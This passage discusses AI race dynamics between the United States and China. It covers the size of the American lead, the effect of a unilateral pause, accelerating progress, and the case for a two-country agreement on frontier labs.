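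Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. Trump's claim of a year or more is towards the top of that range.

A six-month pause by American labs alone would cut a seven-month lead over Chinese labs to one month if the Chinese labs carried on at the same pace. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two. The United States could not delay that long on its own without falling behind, unless chip controls also slowed China considerably.

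The same seven-month lead could matter more later. In Gan's baseline, labs take 15 of the 18 months to get halfway in capability and cover the second half in the last three. When the leader finished, a rival seven months behind would be in month 11, less than halfway. If progress accelerates like this, the leader has more to lose by pausing and the laggard has more reason to take risks. Zvi is less worried, and thinks the American lead is large enough for labs to take reasonable precautions.

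China's closeness to the frontier also makes an agreement simpler to negotiate. If the labs near the frontier are all American or Chinese, two governments can cover them. The agreement would be enough until labs in other countries reached the limit. If the best of those labs were two years behind, Washington and Beijing would have two years to bring that lab's government into the agreement. Published weights would shorten that period, because an outside lab could build on an existing model instead of training its own.

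A two-country deal is therefore most complete when China is close behind, but Roussel and colleagues expect the temptation to race to be strongest when the two countries are nearly level. With a larger American lead, American labs would lose less by waiting, but China would be more reluctant to stop while behind.
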